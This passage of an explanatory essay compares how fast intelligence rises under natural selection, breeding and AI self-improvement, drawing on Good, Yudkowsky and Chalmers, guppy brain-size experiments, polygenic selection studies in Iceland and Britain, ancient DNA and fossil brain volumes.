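# How fast intelligence rises under selection and under deliberate enhancement, and what arguments about self-improvement assume

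## What is being compared, and how a rate of gain is measured

An intelligence explosion is a dramatic acceleration in the progress of artificial intelligence, driven by AI's own contribution to the work. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, people would build only the first such machine. It could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the subject, traces the idea to a text Good wrote in 1959.

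Good's argument implies that intelligence would rise, but not how fast. A better designer might need an afternoon or a century to produce the next design, and each improvement might be larger or smaller than the last. Good expected the first such machine by 2000, as Chalmers (2010) records in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of the argument, but that forecast was about when the process would start, not its speed. For evidence of the speed, people have looked at how intelligence rose in the past through evolution, breeding, schooling and engineering, all of which have dated histories. Can we use those histories to estimate how fast Good's process would go?

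Historical cases of growth do not all follow the same curve. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky (2013) collected about a dozen curves. World economic output has grown roughly exponentially. So has the number of scientific papers, although he suspects that in many fields the amount of real progress per year has stayed about the same. With so many curves, anyone can pick one that suits a favourite conclusion. Yudkowsky proposes asking of each case what went in, what came out and what process turned one into the other.

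The last of these matters because human brains of essentially one design produced every technology on record. Engineers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip roughly every eighteen months for decades. Yudkowsky objects to simply extending that trend because the pace depends on the engineers, not the calendar, and minds that ran a million times faster would hardly need eighteen months for the next chip. He also gives the obvious reply that anyone can count transistors, but nobody has measured the "difficulty" of chip design that he thinks underlies the trend. The reply has some force. If faster minds took over the work, we would expect the doubling time to shorten, but we don't know by how much.

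### Selection and deliberate enhancement

Selection is change in a population, or in a set of candidates, that happens because some variants leave more copies than others. Deliberate enhancement means raising intelligence by an intervention chosen for that purpose, whether genetic, educational, medical or in software. The two can overlap, because the first term describes a mechanism and the second a purpose. A breeder who runs a hundred rats through a maze and mates only the quickest learners is selecting deliberately, as is an engineer who makes random changes to a program, scores thousands of variants and keeps the best. Each can also occur without the other, since the human brain evolved by selection that nobody intended, and a teacher who explains long division enhances deliberately without selecting.

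The rate of gain depends partly on the mechanism, because selection has to wait for copies of a gene to spread. Yudkowsky uses standard population genetics to estimate the spread of a mutation that gives its bearers a 3 per cent advantage in a sexually reproducing population of 100,000. The mutation has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading to everyone rather than dying out, and if it succeeds, it takes about 768 generations. At 25 years per human generation, that is about 19,000 years for one improvement, though many mutations can spread at the same time. He adds that a programmer can put together a mechanism with hundreds of interlocking parts in a day. This is a sound comparison of time, but it can't show precisely how much larger one gain is than the other, because there is no common unit for measuring a gene variant and a page of code. Deliberate selection can also be faster than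 natural selection, because a breeder who mates only the top tenth of the animals selects far more strongly than a 3 per cent difference in offspring does.

### Gain, length and feedback

Selection and deliberate enhancement both raise intelligence in rounds, such as a biological generation or the building of one AI model by its predecessor. How fast intelligence rises depends on how much each round gains, how long the round takes (its generation time), and whether its gain makes the next round's gain larger or the next round shorter (feedback). In biology, generation time is the average age of parents when their children are born.

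Yudkowsky uses a physics example to show why the gain per round and the length of a round should be measured separately. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction. Each neutron in the pile led, on average, to 1.0006 neutrons in the next round, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge late, from the decay of fission products, and without these delayed neutrons each neutron would have led to fewer than one in the next round. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. A doubling takes about 1,150 rounds in either case, but the average round is more than a thousand times longer when the reaction depends on delayed neutrons.

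Yudkowsky uses k, the multiplication factor from nuclear physics, only as shorthand for the return on thinking used to improve thinking. If k is below 1, the process dies out. If k is slightly above 1, it grows much as the world economy has, and if k is far above 1, the result is an intelligence explosion.

The feedback from intelligence to the process that raises it differs most between natural selection and AI. Natural selection consists of mutation, inheritance and unequal reproduction, and a cleverer animal changes these very little. Its young mutate at much the same rate and still have to grow up. Intelligence does have some influence on selection. Yudkowsky suggests that as human ancestors did more with their brains, more of the competition among them depended on intelligence, which strengthened selection for it. That would have changed the direction of selection but not the mechanism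 by which it works.

When an AI system helps to build a successor that is better at building the next version, the process is usually called recursive self-improvement. For example, a system might write better training code, which produces a successor that can improve the code further. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper published by the research organisation Forethought, applies the term to everything from people doing nearly all of the work to AI doing all of it. The share done by AI matters greatly because a better AI speeds up only that share. If AI does a tenth of the work, the other nine tenths take as long as before.

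A round of AI development also has no fixed length. A system can redesign its scaffold (the software around a model that supplies it with tools and instructions) in seconds. Improving the main training process takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips may take decades. The fast rounds cover only a small part of what makes an AI system better, so *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* predicts that they will soon stop yielding improvements if the other parts don't improve.

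### The shapes a gain can take

Suppose a capability starts at 100 on some scale. A one-off step takes it to 120, where it stays, as when a drug lifts performance and a second dose adds nothing. If every round of improvement adds 20, growth is linear, giving 120, 140 and 160. Exponential growth adds a fixed proportion each round, so 20 per cent gives 120, 144 and 173. If the rounds are equally long, the doubling time stays constant. In super-exponential growth the proportional rate keeps rising, so doublings come faster and faster. Gains of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in successive rounds, for example, give 110, 132 and 172. Any of these curves may flatten later, and the early part of an S-shaped curve is hard to tell from an exponential.

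Singular growth is super-exponential growth that, in the model, reaches infinity at a finite date. In Chalmers's example, a machine takes two years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. Each successor does the same, but because it runs twice as fast as its predecessor, it needs half the time. The second round therefore takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months, and infinitely many rounds fit into four years.

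Growth in this example is singular because the rounds get shorter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that a process that moves in rounds can have singular growth only if the time per round falls towards zero quickly enough. Even a fixed gain per round is then sufficient, whereas no finite gains are sufficient if the rounds stay the same length, however steeply the gains rise. This requirement rules out singular growth for any biological process in which offspring must mature, and makes it unlikely for AI, because training runs, experiments and factories probably all need some minimum time. Chalmers also expects physical law to stop his sequence short of infinity. But growth can be very fast without being singular. AI that only made research ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into a year without changing the shape of the curve.

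### The problem of scale

All these shapes assume a scale for intelligence, but there is no agreed one. Chalmers acknowledges that Good's argument requires that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems, and he adopts a single measure for all systems as a simplifying assumption. Others disagree about what the measure should capture. Yudkowsky's working definition is efficient optimisation across domains, which means hitting narrow targets among vast numbers of possibilities, with little computation, in fields as different as chess and dam building. He concedes that little in the historical record corresponds directly to this definition. The AI researcher François Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so two systems with the same skills can differ in intelligence. Even if everyone agreed on the concept, they would still need a way to put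 numbers on it.

IQ is the most familiar attempt to measure intelligence. Test makers give a test to a large sample of people, rank the results within each age group, and fit the ranks to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. A score of 115 puts a person ahead of about 84 per cent of the sample, and 130 ahead of about 98 per cent. The scale has no true zero, so ratios of scores are meaningless. Someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with 70, and Chalmers's "10% more intelligent" can't be converted into IQ points. If a whole population improved, new norms would put its average back at 100. On the bell curve, only about one person in 76 billion would score 200 or higher, and roughly eight billion people are alive, so an IQ of 1,000 for a machine would be meaningless because it wouldn't correspond to any rank among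 people.

Elo ratings rank chess players by their results. The model behind them assigns every player a strength, such that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. The rating is the logarithm of that strength, scaled so that a 400-point difference corresponds to odds of ten to one. If a program climbs from 2,000 to 2,400, then 2,800, then 3,200, at equal intervals, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against an opponent who stays at 2,000 grow exponentially, from even to 10, 100 and 1,000 to one. Whether progress in computer chess is "linear", as some papers call it, therefore depends partly on the choice of scale.

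Arguments about diminishing returns have the same weakness. Yudkowsky cites the observation that exponentially more computing power, given to an unchanged chess program, brings only linear gains in Elo. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of computing power adds 60 points. That multiplies the odds by about 1.4, so the odds grow roughly as the square root of the computing power. The returns still diminish, but far less severely when measured in odds than in Elo points. Software also affects the rating. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, had a rating of around 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations a second. By Yudkowsky's figures, a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion. With better software and a fifth of the computing power, it would have odds of about 18 to one against Deep Blue.

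Extinct species have no ratings. Yudkowsky argues that evolution shows no sign of diminishing returns, since *Homo sapiens* followed *Homo erectus* after 1.8 million years, while the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* had taken 3.2 million. He also raises the objection that fossil dates don't establish how large each cognitive step was. Anatomists can measure brain volume, but they can't convert it into IQ points. Among living people, the two correlate at only about 0.3, which leaves about nine tenths of the variation in IQ unexplained.

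One therefore cannot compare IQ points per generation with points per year on an AI benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) and call the larger number faster. Calling evolution linear and AI exponential also means little unless one names the scale for each. Geneticists often divide a gain by the trait's standard deviation in the starting population, which helps when comparing two studies of the same trait. But a standard deviation of brain size in fish is not equivalent to one of IQ in people, and a handful of AI models is not a population in the sense this method requires.

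Generation times, by contrast, are measured in years or seconds, so we can compare them across every case. We also need no unit to determine whether the improved product takes part in the next round of improvement. Singular growth remains singular when we replace a quantity with its logarithm, because if one goes to infinity by a certain date, so does the other.

That holds only while both scales are open-ended. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a "time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares this to an engineer's mean time between failures, which can shoot up to infinity while the share of correct answers rises only to 100 per cent. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer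 work in METR's tests, but it might still learn more slowly than a person or lack originality.

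## Selection one generation at a time: guppies bred for larger brains, and people today

In a species that reproduces sexually, selection changes a trait by one step per generation. Breeders predict the size of that step with a short formula, the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

Here R is the response to selection, which is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next, and h² is the heritability of the trait. S is the selection differential, which is the difference between the average of those who became parents and the average of their whole generation, including those who had no children. The parents' average counts each parent once per child.

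Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, in a given population and environment, that is associated with additive genetic differences. A genetic difference is additive if a variant raises or lowers the trait by the same amount whatever other variants the individual carries. Children inherit these effects from their parents, but they don't inherit the benefits of a good teacher or a lucky test day, and reproduction breaks up combinations of variants that work only together. The children of selected parents therefore keep only a fraction of their parents' advantage over the old average, and that fraction is the heritability.

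Suppose the average IQ in a population is 100, the parents of the next generation average 103, and heritability is 0.5. The selection differential is 3 points, so the response is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points. The children should average 101.5 if they grow up in the same conditions as their parents. At 30 years per generation, that is 0.5 points a decade. A rise of 15 points, one standard deviation, would take ten generations, or 300 years.

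The parents in this example are only a fifth of a standard deviation above average. If a breeder mates only the top quarter of the animals, the parents are about 1.27 standard deviations above average, and at the same heritability the next generation's average rises by 0.64 standard deviations.

A higher average does not by itself increase either term on the right-hand side. If heritability and the selection differential stay the same, the average rises linearly, by the same amount each generation. In practice, heritability tends to fall under long selection, because favoured variants contribute little to the variation once nearly everyone has them. Heritability also depends on the environment. If every child in a country received equally good schooling, the environmental part of the variation would shrink and heritability would rise, although nobody's genes had changed. For the same reason,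 a high heritability doesn't mean that better schooling or nutrition would have little effect.

### Guppies bred for larger brains

Guppies mature within months, so a laboratory can breed several generations in a few years. In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues at Uppsala University reported in *Current Biology* that they had bred guppies for large and small brains relative to body size. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies*, a later paper on the same fish, explains the procedure. Weighing a guppy's brain requires killing and dissecting the fish, so the researchers first let each pair produce at least two clutches. They then compared each parent's brain weight with the weight expected for a fish of its length, and added together the two differences for each pair.

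The researchers started with three groups of 75 pairs. From each group they founded one line with the offspring of the top quarter of pairs by brain size and another with the offspring of the bottom quarter. In later generations they bred from the offspring of the 30 largest-brained pairs in each large-brained line and the 30 smallest-brained pairs in each small-brained line. The repetition matters because brain size can drift by chance in a small population, but the lines from all three groups are unlikely to diverge in the same direction by chance.

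After two generations, the relative brain size of the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 9 per cent, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*, a genetic follow-up. That gap combines changes in opposite directions. If the lines moved equally far, each changed by a little over 2 per cent per generation. The follow-up attributes the fast response to genetic variation already present in the fish, so it did not require new mutations.

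The gap kept widening, but apparently more slowly. *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size*, a study of guppy vision, reports a difference of 13.6 per cent in the fourth generation. The gap had grown by about 2.3 percentage points per generation since the second, compared with 4.5 at the start. For the fifth generation, *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports a difference of 15.4 per cent and 11.9 per cent more neurons, whereas the vision study reports about 12.5 per cent for its own fish. The slowdown is plausible but not established, because these measurements differ so much.

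The original experiment tested whether guppies with larger brains were better at learning to use number as a cue. Scientific American reported that large-brained females did much better than small-brained females, but that large-brained males seemed to have no advantage. The result for males may be a poor measure of their ability, since later experimenters found it difficult to motivate male guppies with food. In *A larger brain confers a benefit*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) gave males a maze with a female to find, and the large-brained males learned the route faster.

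Scientific American reports that the large-brained guppies had smaller guts, by 20 per cent in males and 8 per cent in females, and 19 per cent fewer offspring. This fits the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which holds that animals offset the high energy use of a large brain by reducing other organs that use a lot of energy, such as the gut. The gain in one round of selection also made the next round harder, because fewer offspring left the breeder fewer candidates to choose from. In the wild, a 19 per cent loss of offspring would work against larger brains unless cleverer fish survived or mated more often.

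The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe challenged the inference from larger brains to better learning. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended it in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, pointing to the females' results. A heavier brain need not have more capacity for learning, because a whole brain includes regions that control vision, movement and hormones. Selection on brain size can also change behaviour in ways that affect test results. In *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014) found that larger brains went with a more proactive personality. A bolder fish may do better on a learning task because it approaches the apparatus sooner.

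*Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports another learning test, in which larger-brained guppies showed no advantage. The researchers tested 96 females from the seventh generation on serial reversal learning, in which the experimenter repeatedly switches which choice brings the reward, so the animal has to drop a rule it has just learned. The guppy experiments are therefore strong evidence that brain size can respond to selection within a few generations, but weaker evidence that general learning ability rises with it. They may also be a poor guide to other animals. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello told National Geographic, in *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, that she hesitated to extend the conclusion beyond guppies and wanted similar work on mammals such as mice, because larger brains may have different drawbacks in other species.

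### Selection in Iceland and Britain

Nobody selects people in this way, but some people have more children than others, and if those differences are correlated with genetic differences, the population changes genetically. Researchers measure the change with polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. The estimates come from studies that use DNA from hundreds of thousands of people to measure how strongly each variant is correlated with the trait.

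Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, used about 620,000 points in the genome to calculate a score for years of education. They estimated the points' effects on education in 278,948 people outside Iceland, then applied the score to Icelanders, whose family trees are almost complete for those born after 1910. The score accounted for only 3.74 per cent of the variation in education, but that was enough to detect a relationship with family size among 109,120 people born between 1910 and 1975.

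Women had 0.084 fewer children on average for each additional standard deviation in their polygenic score, and men had 0.054 fewer. The women in the sample had 2.84 children on average and the men 2.73. Mothers, weighted by their number of children, therefore scored about 0.030 standard deviations below the average for all women (0.084 ÷ 2.84), and fathers scored about 0.020 below the average for all men. The selection differential is the average of these two gaps, about 0.025. It is also the expected response to selection, because a polygenic score is a sum of additive effects, so a child's expected score is the average of its parents' scores. The heritability in the breeder's equation is therefore 1 for the score, though not for education.

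Generation time affects this result in two ways. Dividing each parent's contribution by the average age at which women (27.5) and men (30.0) had their children gives a decline of 0.0087 standard deviations per decade. People with high scores also had their children later, so their families have fewer generations per century. Including this delay raises the estimated decline to 0.0104.

Kong and colleagues then checked the calculation against the scores of people born in different years. The average fell by 0.018 standard deviations per decade among people born from 1910 to 1990, but this overstates the decline because people with higher scores tend to live longer. The older Icelanders still alive to give a sample therefore had unusually high scores. Among those born from 1940 onwards, for whom early death matters less, the decline was 0.012 per decade, reasonably close to the estimate from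 family size. The researchers settled on an estimate of about 0.010 per decade.

To convert this decline into IQ points, they used data from 1,577 Icelanders who had taken an intelligence test. Each standard deviation of the score was associated with 3.8 IQ points, so the measured decline corresponds to 0.038 points per decade, or roughly a tenth of a point per generation. They also estimated that the decline would be 0.30 points per decade if a complete score accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in education and the missing variants had the same relationship to family size and IQ as the measured ones.

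The extrapolation has some support. A weaker version of the score, which accounted for 2.52 per cent of the variation, declined more slowly, and the difference was almost exactly what the method predicts. But this test only compares a very weak score with a slightly less weak one, and it doesn't check the conversion to IQ. The figure of 0.038 is based on measured variants, while 0.30 depends on assumptions about variants that nobody had measured. Test scores in several countries rose by about 3 points a decade during the twentieth century, ten times even the larger figure, and most researchers attribute that rise to changes in the environment.

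The Icelandic pattern came mostly from early parenthood. Without the 18 per cent of children born to mothers aged 21 or younger, the women's score no longer correlates with family size. Time spent in education explains only part of the difference. Among women with data on both score and education, adjusting for the education they had completed reduced the effect of the score on the number of children only from 0.097 to 0.071.

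Selection in Britain runs in the same direction. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, calculated 33 polygenic scores for 409,629 people in UK Biobank, a large health study, and compared each person's number of children with the average for people born in the same year. People whose scores predicted more education, higher earnings and better health tended to have fewer children. Several average scores, not all of them related to education, moved by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation over 30 years of births. That is of the same order as the change in Iceland, though emigration and the make-up of the sample may account for some of the British change.

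UK Biobank's volunteers don't represent the whole population, and the unweighted estimates understated selection. When Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui reweighted the sample to match the population on education, health, employment and other characteristics, the estimated effects grew by 48 per cent on average. Selection was strongest among people with low incomes and little education, and among those not living with a partner, and it reversed direction among older parents.

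An economic theory of family size may explain these differences. People with higher potential earnings can more easily afford children, but they also lose more income when they take time away from work. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui propose that the lost income matters more at low incomes and for single parents, while the two effects roughly balance at higher incomes. Completed education accounted for about a quarter of the typical effect of a score on family size, which supports part of the explanation but leaves most of the effect unexplained.

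Selection can also act in opposite directions in men and women. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports this for education itself, rather than genetic scores, and cites similar findings from Norway, Finland and Sweden. Since children inherit from both parents, these opposite pressures partly cancel. These complications make the present direction of selection a poor basis for long forecasts. The British sample includes only people born before 1970, and a change in when people have children, or in who can afford them, could weaken or reverse the pattern within a generation.

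### Ten thousand years of ancient DNA

Over a much longer period, selection appears to have favoured higher scores. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, and from 6,438 modern people. Ali Akbari and David Reich at Harvard led the team, which released a preprint in 2024 and published the final version in *Nature* in April 2026.

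The main difficulty was separating selection from migration. When farmers or herders moved into a region, they brought their own mix of gene variants, so the frequencies changed even if no variant gave an advantage. Akbari and colleagues first used the genetic similarity between individuals to predict how common each variant should be in each person's population. They then tested whether knowing when the person lived improved the prediction. A variant that became steadily more common everywhere, beyond what ancestry could explain, was probably under selection.

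By this method, the average polygenic score for intelligence-test performance rose by 0.74 standard deviations over 10,000 years, with a standard error of 0.12. The score for years of schooling rose by 0.63. At 30 years per generation, the intelligence score rose by about 0.002 standard deviations per generation, or 0.07 per millennium. Most of that rise happened more than about 2,000 years ago, and the trend since then has been close to zero. The Icelandic schooling score is declining by 0.010 standard deviations per decade, about sixteen times as fast as the schooling score rose in the ancient data. If the decline continued, it would cancel a rise of 0.63 in a little over six centuries. The comparison is only approximate because the two studies built their scores from different data.

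Akbari and colleagues tested whether leftover traces of migration could have produced the result. They repeated the schooling analysis with effects estimated in East Asia, where population history is unrelated to that of ancient Europe, and found the same trend. Effects estimated by comparing members of the same family pointed the same way, but more weakly, because those studies are smaller. The team found no trend in the score for brain volume, even though it correlates with the score for schooling. An increase in the intelligence score is therefore not evidence that brains grew. The fossil record of brain size is separate evidence and covers a much longer period.

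The 0.74 standard deviations refer to the spread of the polygenic score, which captures only part of the variation in test results, so they aren't evidence that people would have gained the equivalent 11 IQ points. Nobody took intelligence tests or attended school during most of the period, so selection must have acted on other traits. Akbari and colleagues note that the variants behind the rise overlap heavily with those that lower body fat and the risk of diabetes. Selection on metabolism might account for some of the trend, but their analysis can't determine which trait mattered.

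### Why polygenic scores don't support comparisons between populations

The difference between two present-day populations' average scores doesn't measure a genetic difference in intelligence, because most variants in a score don't affect the trait themselves. They are markers that people in the studied population usually inherit together with a variant that does. People in another population may inherit the same marker with a different neighbouring variant, in which case the estimated effect no longer applies.

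Errors can also accumulate. In any large sample, people with different ancestry may live in different conditions, and the estimated effect of a variant that is more common in one group can then include some of the effect of those conditions. Each error may be tiny, but a genetic score adds up thousands of them, and they can all be in the same direction. Akbari and colleagues found an overwhelming trend in the genetic score for height when they used a simple analysis, but it disappeared once they corrected for population structure.

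Even a polygenic score without these errors couldn't establish why two populations have different average test results. Researchers estimate the effects of genetic variants among people who share a broadly similar environment, and environments can differ more between populations than within them. Heritability can't explain the difference either, because it describes variation within one population. In Iceland, the average polygenic score fell across generations. If test scores rose there as they did in other countries, anyone who used polygenic scores to infer how the generations' test results differed would have got the direction wrong.

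### The cost of selection

These studies measure how fast selection has changed particular traits. A 1957 argument by J. B. S. Haldane, one of the founders of population genetics, bears on how fast it could possibly change them. For one gene variant to replace another, individuals without the new variant have to die early or leave fewer offspring. Haldane added up these losses over the whole replacement and found that the total depends mainly on how rare the new variant is at the start. Stronger selection completes the replacement sooner but concentrates the losses in fewer generations.

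Haldane estimated that for one gene variant to replace another, the total number of individuals that die or fail to reproduce because of selection is typically about 30 times the size of the population. If a population can lose a tenth of its reproduction to selection in each generation, one replacement takes 300 generations, or 9,000 years at 30 years each. In Haldane's calculation, variants that spread at the same time share the same limited supply of offspring. A couple who can raise at most six children leave less room for selection than a fish that produces hundreds of young.

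The geneticist Motoo Kimura connected this cost with information in 1961. If a variant begins as one copy among 1,024 and ends up in everyone, selection has picked out one possibility from 1,024, or 10 bits of information. A limit on how much selection a population can sustain therefore also limits how much information its genome can gain. In 1995 Robert Worden derived a "speed limit" of a few bits per generation for a whole organism, and less than a bit for any one part of it, such as the brain.

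The physicist David MacKay showed in his 2003 textbook on information theory that sex can raise the limit considerably. Without recombination, the mixing of both parents' genes in their offspring, good new mutations that arise in different families compete, and at most one family can take over. With recombination, a child can inherit both mutations. Mixing also restores the variation between individuals after each round of selection, so the next round has very good and very bad combinations to act on. In MacKay's model, a population without recombination gains about one bit per generation, whereas one with recombination can gain on the order of the square root of the genome's size in bits, or about 10,000 bits per generation for a genome of 100 million bits. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory*, which traces the history of these ideas, also credits MacKay with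 this result.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, revised the limit again. They define genetic information by how far selection shifts the likely outcomes of evolution away from what chance alone would produce. If selection fixes a particular DNA letter at each of n positions, it has added 2n bits, since there are four letters to choose from. It can also make one letter only slightly more likely than another, which adds a small fraction of a bit. For a sexual population of N individuals, they prove that the information gained in one generation can't exceed

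2N × C

where C is the cost of selection, a measure of how much the expected number of offspring varies between individuals. When selection is weak, C is roughly the variance in relative fitness divided by 1.39. Suppose that N is 10,000 and the variance is 0.01, so that individuals typically differ from the average by about 10 per cent in expected offspring. Then C is about 0.0072, and the ceiling is 144 bits per generation. In an asexual population the factor of 2 disappears and the ceiling is half as high.

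Kimura and Worden got stricter limits because they treated selection as a process that removes chance. If only the carriers of a new variant may reproduce, the variant takes over in one generation, but the population gains just one bit per unit of the cost of selection. Most of that cost comes from forcing the variant to spread in an extremely unlikely way. Weak selection leaves the variant's path largely to chance and only shifts the odds of the outcome, and the population can then gain up to N bits per unit of cost. This matters for traits such as intelligence, where thousands of variants have tiny effects. In one of Hledík and colleagues' simulations, selection at each of 1,000 positions in the genome was so weak that it contributed less than a tenth of a bit, but together the positions held about 88 bits.

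The higher ceiling also makes the ancient-DNA results less surprising. Akbari and colleagues estimate that directional selection acted on at least 3,800 places in the genome, in a period for which Haldane's figures allow about one complete replacement. The numbers differ partly because Haldane was counting rare variants that spread to the whole population, while most of the variants in West Eurasia only became somewhat more or less common. Directional selection accounted for only about 2 per cent of the change in variant frequencies, with the rest due to migration, chance and other forces.

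But populations may gain far less than this ceiling allows, because some of the available selection only removes harmful new mutations, which preserves what the genome already holds. Bits of genetic information also don't convert into IQ points or brain weight, since one change to a growth gene might affect the brain more than a hundred changes elsewhere.

Hledík and colleagues note that beyond a certain strength, selection brings a larger response in the next generation but a smaller one in the long run, because it discards variants that later generations could have used. A larger breeding population preserves more of these variants, but the breeder has to raise and measure more animals in every generation.

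## How fast the human brain evolved

Fossil skulls extend the record of human evolution from thousands of years to millions. The brain decays, but the braincase preserves its approximate size. Anthropologists measure the volume inside the braincase, called the endocranial volume, with a cast or a CT scan. It is slightly larger than the brain's volume because the skull also holds fluid and membranes. Casts and scans of the same skull can give different results. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) cites a skull from Ngawi in Java that measured 870 cm³ by cast and 959 cm³ by scan, a difference of 10 per cent.

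Their survey covers the hominins, which are living humans and the extinct species more closely related to us than to chimpanzees. The table gives the survey's figures for some of the best-known species. For comparison, a chimpanzee's brain averages 405 cm³.

| Species | Years ago | Average (cm³) | Range (cm³) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million | 446 | 387–550 | 4 |
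| *Homo habilis* | about 2.0–1.5 million | 609 | 509–687 | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (Kenya) | about 1.6–1.5 million | 825 | 750–900 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3–0.1 million | 959 | 780–1,225 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 | 1,227 | 1,165–1,325 | 6 |
| Neanderthals | about 175,000–40,000 | 1,415 | 1,172–1,740 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Upper Palaeolithic | about 50,000–12,000 | 1,499 | 1,285–1,775 | 29 |
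| *Homo sapiens*, today | – | 1,330 | 1,250–1,730 | over 500 |

The oldest skull in the survey, a *Sahelanthropus* from Chad, is about 7 million years old and held a brain of roughly 365 cm³. Hominin brains therefore stayed close to ape size for more than half of hominin history. Some species still had small brains much later. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago with a brain of around 510 cm³, and *Homo floresiensis* lived on Flores, Indonesia, about 100,000 years ago with a brain of around 430 cm³.

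### Darwins and haldanes

Brain volume in the lineage leading to modern humans rose from roughly 450 to 1,350 cm³ in about 3 million years. At 25 years per generation, it tripled in 120,000 generations, a rise of about 0.0009 per cent per generation. The average increase per generation was 7.5 mm³, about the volume of a cube with 2 mm sides.

Biologists express such rates in two units. The darwin, which Haldane proposed in 1949, is a change by a factor of e (about 2.72) per million years. It uses natural logarithms, so a doubling counts the same in a mouse as in an elephant. For the human brain,

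ln(1,350 ÷ 450) ÷ 3 = 1.10 ÷ 3 = 0.37 darwins

The haldane, named after him, is a change of one standard deviation per generation. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, takes the standard deviation of brain size in living people as 0.10 on the logarithmic scale, or about 10 per cent of the volume. The rise of 1.10 is then 11 standard deviations over 120,000 generations, or about 0.00009 haldanes. From 233 skulls covering 3.19 million years, Gingerich estimates a similar rate of 0.42 darwins, or about 0.0001 haldanes.

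The guppy lines bred in Uppsala changed far faster, by an estimated 2 per cent per generation, more than 2,000 times the human average. At that pace a brain would triple in about 50 generations, or less than 1,300 years for humans. The gap is wider in darwins, because darwins measure change over years rather than generations, and guppies breed quickly. If a guppy generation takes half a year, each line changed at about 43,000 darwins.

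The guppy figure is for brain size relative to body length, whereas the hominin figure includes growth that came with larger bodies. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, a review of brain evolution, hominin brain growth was closely linked to body weight at first and became more independent of it over the last 500,000 years. Adjusting for body size would lower the hominin rate and widen the gap between it and the guppy rate.

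### Why long intervals give low rates

Selection may have been able to enlarge human brains faster than the low average suggests, because the average over 3 million years includes every pause and reversal. Similarly, if a man spends a day wandering around a city and ends up 5 km from home, his net speed is about 0.2 km an hour, even though he walked much faster than that.

How much a rate falls as the interval grows depends on the kind of change. If a trait moves steadily in one direction, the rate is the same over any interval. If each generation's change is in a random direction, the net change grows only with the square root of time, so an interval 100 times as long gives a rate a tenth as high. If a trait fluctuates around a fixed value, the net change hardly grows, and the same longer interval gives a rate about a hundredth as high.

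Gingerich compared every pair of dates in his series, which gave 4,747 rates over intervals from about 20 to more than 100,000 generations. The typical rate was about 27 times lower when the interval was 100 times as long, a pattern between those expected from random change and from no change. Extending the trend back to an interval of one generation gave a rate of 0.15 standard deviations per generation, or about 1.5 per cent of brain volume. That is almost exactly the median of 814 rates measured in living populations in the field, and it is not far from the guppies' rate. If every step had gone in the same direction, the whole increase in his series would have taken about 90 generations instead of the 127,600 it took.

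The estimate of 0.15 is weaker than this agreement suggests. Successive dates in the series are typically 10,000 years, or 400 generations, apart. Over that interval, Gingerich's trend implies a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations, roughly what we would expect between two random skulls from an unchanging population. The high short-term rates may therefore reflect individual differences and dating errors rather than evolution. When Gingerich averaged the skulls within periods of 100,000 years, the one-generation rate fell to 0.009, and smoothing the averages lowered it to 0.003. Even 0.003 is about 30 times the long-term average. The work on guppies and the field studies also directly measured fast change over a few generations, so the argument that the long-term average isn't an upper limit doesn't depend on the fossils.

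This also weakens the common impression that human brains evolved unusually fast. Some anthropologists have suggested that ordinary selection needed a boost from plasticity, the variation that the environment produces during development. *Evolving a Field*, a 2026 paper on theory in the study of human evolution, objects that such proposals lack a framework for deciding which rates need a special explanation.

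### Gradual growth or jumps

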